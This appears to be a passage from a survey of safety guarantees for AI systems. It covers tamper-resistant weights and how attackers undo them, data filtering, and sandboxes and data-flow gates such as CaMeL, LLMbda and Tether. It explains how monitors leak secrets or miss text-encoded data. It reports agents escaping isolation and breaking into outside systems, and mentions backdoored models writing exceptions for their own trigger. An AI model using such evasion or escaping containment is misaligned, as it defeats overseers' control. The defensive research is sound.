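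The size of the training steps matters as much as their number. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how many steps models needed to exceed 60% on a biology test. With the largest steps they tried, an undefended Llama-3.1-8B needed about 10 steps, nine defended versions needed between 20 and 66, and the strictly filtered Deep Ignorance model needed about 126. With steps a third as large, the filtered model reached only 47.6% after 510 steps. The resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured over 10,000 steps is not directly comparable, because they removed questions a model could guess from the answer options alone.

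### Why curvature slows training

Rosati and colleagues' February paper goes on to explain when a defence of this kind can work at all. The key quantity is curvature, which describes how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Take a loss with two weights,

$$L(u,v) = \tfrac12\left(Cu^2 + v^2\right),$$

where $C$ is the curvature in the direction of $u$. One training step with step size $\eta$ gives

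$$u \leftarrow (1-\eta C)\,u, \qquad v \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,v.$$

If $\eta$ exceeds $2/C$, then $u$ overshoots by more with each step and training diverges. With $C = 1$, a step size of 1 brings both weights to zero at once. With $C = 1{,}000{,}000$ and a step size of one millionth, $u$ still reaches zero in one step, but $v$ takes about 693,000 steps to get halfway there. One steep direction is enough to slow progress in all the others, and if the steps become small enough, rounding erases them.

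A defender can create such a direction without changing the model's output. Suppose a small network computes $y = abx$ with $a = b = 1$. Setting $a = 1{,}000$ and $b = 1/1{,}000$ gives the same output for every $x$. But a change to $b$ now affects the output a thousand times as much, and the curvature in that direction is a million times greater.

SpecDef, a method Rosati and colleagues developed, does this with whole matrices. It finds the directions in which a weight matrix stretches its input most, multiplies that stretching by a large factor, and inserts another layer that cancels the effect. The researchers proved that the largest curvature of the loss is at least the stretching times a factor that depends on how the network's matrices line up. Changing ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights takes less than 15 seconds.

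With a factor of 10,000, every attempt to retrain Llama-3.1-8B on the biology material made the model break down within about a dozen steps, at every learning rate tested. The researchers count this as a success for the defence because the attacker is left with a useless model. Before any attack, the defended models scored within about one percentage point of the originals on standard tests. Training algorithms designed to cope with curvature did not defeat the defence when the factor was large enough.

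A factor that is too small can help the attacker. On the 20-billion-weight model, a factor of 1,000 let the attack reach its target in about 16 steps instead of 580 at the lowest learning rate, although at least one run became unstable.

The formulas that connect curvature with training time give a number of steps that is enough for an attacker even in the worst case. Greater curvature raises that number, but it doesn't prove that every attack on a particular model must take that many steps.

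### What an informed attacker can undo

Rosati and colleagues then proved a limit on their own approach. Under standard assumptions about a network's other parts, the only way to raise curvature without bound while keeping the output the same is to change the weight matrices. And whatever a defender does to the matrices, an attacker can spread over more layers. If the greatest stretching in any of the $n$ layers is $M$, then

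$$\text{at most } (k-1)\,n \text{ extra layers reduce it from } M \text{ to } M^{1/k}.$$

For example, making a network three times as deep reduces a factor of a million to 100. The attacker's compute grows in proportion to $k$, but the defender has to square $M$ to double the $k$ that the attacker needs.

The researchers confirmed this on a model with 360 million weights after applying SpecDef to all its layers. Undoing a factor of 100,000 required a model about four times as large as the defended one, a factor of a million about six times as large, and a factor of ten million about ten times as large. In the last case, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, which a determined attacker could easily tolerate. SpecDef itself is even easier to defeat, because an attacker who recognises the cancelling layers can merge them with their neighbours. The theorem also covers versions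 that hide these layers better.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that no defence that works purely by slowing convergence can provide security against well-resourced attackers. This conclusion is broader than their theorem, which covers only curvature. A defender might also try to slow convergence by trapping training in a bad solution or starting it far from a good one. The researchers argue from earlier work that such traps are rare and hard to find, and that a pre-trained model is already close to good solutions for most tasks, but they do not prove that these methods fail. They still see a use for curvature where there is no adversary, such as stopping a customer from accidentally training away a model's safeguards.

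### Removing information does not certify slow recovery

Data filtering and unlearning appear to avoid this problem. If the dangerous knowledge isn't in the weights, an attacker has to teach it to the model, which should take time. Rosati and colleagues' October 2026 paper tests whether the absence of information can serve as a certificate. It measures information as mutual information, $I(Y;Z)$, which is zero when knowing the model's internal representation $Z$ doesn't help predict the right answer $Y$.

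The counterexample is a model with one weight. The input $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the right answer is $Y = X$, and the model computes $Z = aX$. The developer releases it with $a = 0$. Its output is then always 0, so $I(Y;Z) = 0$ and no decoder, however clever, can extract the answer. The attacker's loss and its slope at release are

$$L(a) = \tfrac12(a-1)^2, \qquad L'(0) = -1.$$

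One step of size 1 moves $a$ from 0 to 1, where the loss is zero. A certificate based on mutual information alone must assign the same number of steps to every model whose mutual information is zero, including this one, so it cannot guarantee more than one step for any of them.

A second example shows that two models whose outputs contain no information can respond very differently to training. Let $Z = abX$. The output is zero for both $(a,b) = (0,1)$ and $(a,b) = (0,0)$. One training step from $(0,1)$ recovers the task completely, but ordinary training from $(0,0)$ never changes the weights because both slopes are zero. However, if an attacker first sets both weights to 0.01, training with the same step size brings the output within 4% of the right answer in seven steps. A guarantee that covers only training from the released weights can therefore fail after a tiny adjustment to them.

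The same reasoning applies to filtering training data. If the developer removes every document in a harmful collection, the weights contain no information about that collection, but the remaining documents may still have taught the model most of what it needs to learn the subject quickly. Similarly, a chemist who has never read about explosives would learn about them faster than a historian would.

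Information can also survive without affecting behaviour. Suppose a one-weight model learns a secret label of $+1$ or $-1$ from a single example, which moves its weight to $0.1$ or $-0.1$. It then trains on 100 examples labelled 0, each of which shrinks the weight by a tenth, so the weight ends at about $\pm 0.0000027$. The output is practically zero, but the weight's sign still reveals the label. In this model, an attacker needs more steps to restore the secret if the model learned it early in training than if it learned it late, although the weight contains the same information in both cases.

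### The Deep Ignorance models after rescaling

To test the argument on real models, Rosati and colleagues took the filtered and unfiltered 6.9-billion-weight models from *Deep Ignorance* and rescaled some of the weights. As with $a$ and $b$ in the curvature example, the rescaling leaves the output unchanged in exact arithmetic but alters how the model responds to training. It needs no data and only one pass through the weights concerned. The researchers then fine-tuned each model for 293 steps on questions from the biology test:

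| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions | Steps to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original form | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, original form | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn fast | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Before rescaling, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered one. Rescaling removed that difference on the training questions. It also made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one, without removing any knowledge. Rosati and colleagues write that filtering "may have little to no tamper-resistance effect" once such rescaling is accounted for, though they limit this conclusion to the runs and training budget they tested.

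The effect was larger in a very small language model after unlearning. With rescaling, the model recovered the lost ability in 25 steps instead of 280, but this comparison comes from a single run.

### The reply from defenders of filtering

Defenders of filtering can accept the theorem and still object to the stronger reading of the experiment. The theorem rules out one type of certificate for models in general, but it doesn't show that a particular filtered language model relearns quickly.

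The October paper's own rule is that a fair comparison has to use the form of each model that learns fastest, because a competent attacker will use it. The main comparison sets a filtered model rescaled to learn fast against an unfiltered model in its original form, which might also learn faster if rescaled. Slowing the unfiltered model down shows that the measurement depends on scaling, but it doesn't give a defender lasting protection, because an attacker can reverse the rescaling.

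The filtered model also remained six percentage points behind on new questions, even after rescaling. With three runs per model and standard deviations of 5.0 and 2.2 points, that gap could be due to chance. But accuracy on new questions is the better measure of restored knowledge, because a model can memorise the answers to training questions. Training for 293 steps also doesn't show what would happen over the 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues ran.

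Filtering also has a practical advantage, because an attacker may need only a handful of examples to remove refusals but needs material that teaches a missing field of knowledge to restore it. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle finding such teaching material would be. They also report that filtering seems to work for whole scientific domains but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests, and that one attempt on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss was ineffective. Hidden conditional behaviour is closer to a tendency than to a field of knowledge, so the favourable results provide little evidence about whether filtering prevents backdoors.

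### What a valid certificate would have to constrain

Rosati and colleagues argue that a certificate must limit the attack's progress, whatever it also establishes about the released model. Suppose someone could prove that no permitted step ever reduces the loss by more than a fraction $\rho$. An attack that starts at loss $L_0$ would then need at least

$$t \ge \frac{\ln(L_0/\epsilon)}{-\ln(1-\rho)}$$

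steps. With $\rho = 0.001$, reducing the loss to a tenth would take at least 2,302 steps. The difficulty is that $\rho$ has to hold everywhere the attack can go. Someone can measure how strongly small changes to the weights affect the output at release, but that relationship changes as the model learns.

The certificate also has to specify the attacks it covers: which weights the attacker may train, which algorithms and step sizes are available, and what the attacker may do to the weights beforehand. If the attacker may apply harmless-looking rescalings, the bound must hold for whichever reachable version of the model trains fastest. If the certificate is supposed to bound the attacker's compute, it has to include the compute used to prepare the weights and allow for larger models, which need more compute per step. It should also state how much general ability the attacker must preserve,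 because a model that gives harmful answers but can no longer reason may be of little use.

No such bound can exceed the cost of training another model without the released weights. The February paper explicitly excludes attackers who can afford to do that, or who can train a new model on the released model's answers.

For backdoors, the certificate would have to cover every trigger and every bad behaviour that matters, since the attacker will choose the combination that is easiest to learn. It would also have to cover direct edits to the weights, whose difficulty can't be measured in training steps. A developer could try to slow all further training, as SpecDef does, but then honest users could not adapt the model, and anyone who later found a backdoor would struggle to remove it by training.

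## Limits placed around a model without changing its weights

If nobody can show that a model's weights are safe, an operator can still restrict what the model is able to do. This is architectural governance, in which ordinary software outside the model enforces the limits. The software acts as a gate $G$ between the model and everything else. Whatever a model with weights $\theta$ proposes when it receives the input $x$, the gate lets through only actions from a permitted set $A$:

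$$\text{for all } \theta \text{ and all } x:\quad G(M_\theta(x)) \in A.$$

The statement covers every possible set of weights, so proving it requires no facts about them. The proof does require that $G$ never returns anything outside $A$ and that the model can act only through $G$. Melo and colleagues proposed one such gate, a judging program that replaces rejected outputs with a safe default.

### Permissions, isolation, data rules and approval

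The simplest limit is to give an agent only the permissions its task requires. An agent with read-only access to a database cannot delete records if the access-control system works and is configured correctly. This is why Zeng and colleagues say that an agent's permissions, rather than the size of the edit, limit the harm their seven-neuron backdoor can do. Matsuoka warns that a misbehaving agent can destroy both the working files and their backups if the same credentials open both.

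Isolated execution means running the agent's commands in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. Programs in the sandbox cannot reach files or networks outside it, as long as the operating system's core (the kernel) and the sandbox software have no exploitable flaws. This assumption is less safe with more capable models. Zeng and colleagues report that in July 2026, during internal security tests with some safeguards switched off, OpenAI's agents bypassed their isolation and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

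Permissions are sometimes too coarse. An agent may need to read customer records and to send email, but together these permissions let it email the records to anyone. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes this point about sandboxes that permit outgoing mail. A system with data-flow rules addresses this problem by labelling each piece of data and checking the label before sending the data anywhere. The operator then has to trust the program that tracks the labels and the person who assigned the first ones.

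Requiring human approval guarantees that no action on a given list happens until a person confirms it. The operator relies on that person's judgement and attention, and on a screen that shows the actual command, because a description written by the model could be false.

### How CaMeL splits, labels and checks a request

CaMeL, a system from 2025, uses data-flow rules against prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions hidden in material that it should only read. Suppose a user asks an agent to email the total of the latest invoice to the company's accountant. CaMeL divides the work between two models, a design that Garby, Gordon and Sands describe in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026):

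1. A privileged model reads the user's request but not the invoice. It writes a short program that fetches the invoice, extracts the total, looks up the accountant's address and sends the email.
2. A quarantined model reads the invoice and returns the total. It cannot use any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value by its source. The total comes from an outside document, so it counts as untrusted, while the address comes from the company's own address book.
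4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy, which might say that an untrusted document must never supply the recipient.

If the invoice contains an instruction to send the company's files elsewhere, the privileged model, which plans the actions, never receives it. This separation also limits some backdoors. A trigger in the invoice could make the quarantined model return a wrong total, but that model cannot send anything. A trigger in the user's own request would reach the privileged model, which could then write a harmful program, though the policy checks would still apply to it. These protections don't require access to the weights, because CaMeL treats each model as a black box.

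Garby and colleagues found two leaks in CaMeL's tracking. First, a program can reveal a secret by not doing something. If it changes a public flag only when a bank balance is low, an unchanged flag reveals that the balance is high. But CaMeL raises the flag's label only when the flag changes, so the unchanged flag still counts as public. The second leak comes from the software around the interpreter, which retries after a policy check blocks an attempt. Whether the check blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no answer, and 14 attempts are enough to reveal a four-digit PIN.

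CaMeL has no theorem that rules out such leaks. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, and proved one for every program in it. The theorem concerns two runs that differ only in data the observer is not supposed to see. Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be the probabilities of what the observer sees in each run, and let $\text{div}$ be the probability that a run never finishes, for instance because a check stops it. Then the total variation distance between the two satisfies

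$$\Delta(\mu,\nu) \le \frac{\text{div}(\mu)+\text{div}(\nu)}{2}.$$

If both runs always finish, the observer learns nothing. If they fail to finish 2% and 4% of the time, the distance is at most 0.03. The proof doesn't restrict what the model writes, so it also covers a model with a backdoor. It does assume that each answer depends only on the conversation and chance, which would be false if a hosted model secretly remembered other conversations.

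The theorem concerns labels, which record where a value came from, not whether it is correct. In LLMbda, values without a label count as trusted and public, so if a backdoored planner wrote an attacker's account number into its program, a check for untrusted data would accept the number. To stop the payment, the operator would need another rule, such as a list of approved accounts.

Garby and colleagues also built a working agent and tested it on simulated banking tasks. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks switched off. Switching those checks on halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed, so strict rules can make an agent considerably less useful.

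### Verified rules for agents that run commands

LLMbda's guarantee covers programs written in its own language, but many agents run commands on an ordinary computer. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Google DeepMind for this case. The system runs each command on a temporary copy of the files, records the command's calls to the operating system, and holds back any network requests. If the policy permits everything the command did, Tether makes the changes permanent and forwards the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

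Suppose a company's inventory is sensitive and a status report is public. The agent uploads the report to an outside website, which the policy permits. It then copies the inventory over the report and issues the same upload command. A filter that checks only commands would have to allow both uploads or block both. Tether blocks the second because copying the inventory over the report also gave the report the inventory's label. It would still block the upload if the agent had first moved the data through several temporary files.

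The labels have an order, from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. Let $\sigma(f)$ be the label of a file $f$ and $T$ the highest label of anything the agent has read. Apart from a detail about folders, the labels change as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{read } f: &\quad T \leftarrow \max(T, \sigma(f)),\\
\text{write } f: &\quad \sigma(f) \leftarrow \max(\sigma(f), T),\\
\text{copy } f \text{ to } g: &\quad \sigma(g) \leftarrow \sigma(f).
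\end{aligned}$$

With rules this simple, one can prove properties of action sequences of any length. Suppose $T$ starts at Sensitive or below. Only reading a file or receiving data from the network can raise it, and the policy forbids both for Secret data. So no permitted action can raise $T$ to Secret, and therefore no sequence of permitted actions can. Sistla and colleagues used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove seven properties of their 24-rule policy, including that Secret data never leave the local network.

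These proofs are about Tether's description of what a command did, so they depend on that description being complete. Sistla and colleagues list what a user must trust: the kernel, the tracing software, the temporary file system, the network proxy, the part of Tether that interprets the recorded events, and Lean itself. An AI attacker got around an early version in 40% of its attempts, partly because Tether missed one way of giving a file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, no attempts succeeded, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that no attack can succeed.

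Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope in recordings of coding agents. It also blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. The team had refined Tether's policy on recordings from the same benchmarks, so a new user might see more false alarms. If attacks are rare, most blocked runs will be harmless, as with a weight scanner's flags.

Tether is conservative by design. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. But it doesn't guarantee protection against the leak through inaction described above, which LLMbda does cover. LLMbda's theorem is stronger than Tether's but applies only to a restricted language, whereas Tether's applies to almost any command.

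### Who writes the policy

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that guarantees of this kind hold only if the policy is correct. Most organisations write their rules in ordinary prose, and existing tools typically use a language model to translate them without validating the result, so any mistake in the translation becomes part of the guarantee. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on an agent's use of tools, likewise notes that a gate without judgement enforces a faulty rule exactly as written.

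Translating written rules into code by machine still has advantages. On a medical benchmark, the method in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) covered substantially more of the written rules than earlier hand-coded enforcement. *ActGov* (2026) lets a language model propose rules but not put them into force. A solver searches the draft for gaps and contradictions, and an administrator reviews it before deployment. Without these checks, a drafting model with a backdoor could write an exception for its own trigger into the policy.

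### An agent with no way out

An agent that reads a company's customer records and writes a monthly summary for the managers might run on a computer with no outbound connection. If the isolation holds, the agent cannot send the records over the network, whatever its weights contain.

The agent can still write a false summary. Suppose that the records contain 1,200 complaints about a faulty heater and the summary mentions 12. To a monitor that looks only at actions, the honest and the dishonest run are identical:

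$$\text{read(records)},\; \text{write(summary)}.$$

Any rule based on these actions must permit both runs or forbid both. A stricter sandbox would make no difference.

The guarantee about the network also doesn't cover what happens to the summary afterward. In a scenario Matsuoka works through, agents that can only draft text pass a harmful instruction to agents that hold credentials. Here, a second agent with email access might read the summary and obey a sentence in it. The summary could also carry data out unnoticed if a manager forwards it. A choice between two synonyms can encode one bit, so 54 such choices are enough to encode a 16-digit card number. Data-flow rules help with both problems because the summary takes on the label of the records, and the software can refuse to pass it on. Anyone who decides to release it anyway must judge the text.

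Architectural limits work for actions that someone can name and block, but they don't establish that a permitted output is true or good. Sistla and colleagues describe the same limit for code, where no monitor of this kind can stop an agent from putting a malicious change into a file it has permission to edit. They estimate that 28.2% of the recorded runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require someone or something to judge the content.

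External limits can guarantee more when part of the output has a checkable definition. The company could have a database program count the complaints and let the model write only the surrounding text. The count would then be right whatever the weights contain, though the model might still describe 1,200 complaints as a minor problem.

### Compared with guarantees about the weights

| | Guarantees about the weights | Limits around the model |
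|---|---|---|
| What a proof covers | A stated property of the network's outputs, so far only for small networks or narrow questions | The absence of certain actions, for any weights |
| Who or what must be trustworthy | The verifier, whoever wrote the formula, and the match between exact and real arithmetic | The kernel, sandbox and gate, and whoever wrote the policy |
| After a model update | Someone has to prove the property again | The limits still apply, unless the new model can break them or gets new permissions |
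| Who can apply it | Someone with access to all the weights | Whoever runs the model, even without access to the weights |

For a company that wants to use a large model today, limits around the model are much more practical. They still work after the model is updated, and a flaw in a few thousand lines of ordinary software is easier to find and fix than one in billions of weights. A customer who uses the model over the internet has to trust the operator that the limits are in place, although hardware attestation could provide evidence about the gate program that enforces them, as well as about the weights.

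A proof about weights would hold for every copy of the file, which is a great advantage over limits placed around a model. Those limits stay on the original computer, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it with no sandbox, no policy and full internet access. Architectural governance can protect an operator from a model, but other people are still exposed if the operator doesn't want limits. Weights that resist misuse would help, but published defences have not held up well against independent attackers.

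### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending such guarantees from a computer's actions to their effects in the world. They define a guaranteed safe system as one with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification sets out which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

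The proposal doesn't depend on how the AI was produced or whether anyone understands it, because the verifier can check individual outputs instead of the weights. For example, a language model that may have a backdoor could translate a program into another programming language, and the verifier would accept the translation only with a proof that it does the same thing as the original. Finding the proof may be very hard, but a few hundred lines of code can check it. In this case the guarantee does cover the quality of the output, because "does the same thing" has a precise meaning. The guarantee also requires very little world model.

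Dalrymple and colleagues rank each part by how much safety it would provide. World models range from none, through descriptions verified against the laws of physics, to specifications that hold in every possible world. Verifiers range from no guarantee, through various kinds of testing, to proofs short enough for people to read. On their scale of 0 to 10, strong guarantees begin at level 8, where testing comes with a calculation of how much it left uncovered.

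They accept that world models will contain errors and suggest including the uncertainty in the guarantee. If a model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a plan that it proves safe will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the guaranteed probability is 99% for ten steps but only 37% for a thousand. To guarantee 99% over a thousand steps, $\varepsilon$ must be about one in 100,000. People's behaviour is especially hard to predict, so one suggestion is to require the proof to hold for every behaviour in a broad range, though fewer plans will pass as the range widens.

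### Objections and replies

One critic, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. The critic would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong. The critic also considers the weights of even small language models intractable for verification tools, but that objection doesn't apply to a verifier that checks only outputs.

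The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) supports part of the criticism. It concludes that accurate predictions alone do not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't show that the resulting guarantees will be strong. They also argue that if an AI can plan reliably enough to be a serious danger, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That doesn't quite follow, because a model accurate enough to find one dangerous plan that works may not be accurate enough for a safety proof, which has to cover every way things could go wrong.

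DNA synthesis shows how much depends on the specification. The critic attacks an earlier proposal that synthesis machines should prove their products safe for humans, which would require far more knowledge of biology than anyone has. Dalrymple and colleagues include among their near-term examples the narrower goal of machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, this limits only named actions, much like blocking a network address, and does not protect against harmful sequences missing from the list.

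For open weights, they also suggest AI chips that provably work only in certain places or for a limited time, or that an authority can switch off remotely. Such limits would apply to a downloaded model too, but only on computers with those chips.

### What became of the programme

The British government's research funding agency ARIA set out to put the proposal into practice with a £59 million programme, which Dalrymple directed at first. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that the original aim was to show that advanced AI could be useful in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers".

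Both parts of that plan have changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI because general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. The £18 million set aside for this work went to software tools for building and checking proofs. Ammann, who has since taken over as director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that the planned demonstrations were based partly on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which events had disproved.

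The programme runs until the end of 2027 and now concentrates on cybersecurity. Its tools should let large numbers of AI agents write software along with proofs that it is correct. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. In an earlier American military research programme, verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Building verified software is a more modest goal than guaranteeing AI's effects on the world. In the talk, the critic also broadly favours using AI for this, though not as a substitute for other safety work.

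Ammann expects that as AI takes over writing proofs, trust will be needed mainly in the specifications and assumptions, which people must still understand and check. The programme plans for AI agents that nobody has to trust blindly, but Ammann acknowledges that their usefulness still depends on how aligned and reliable they are.
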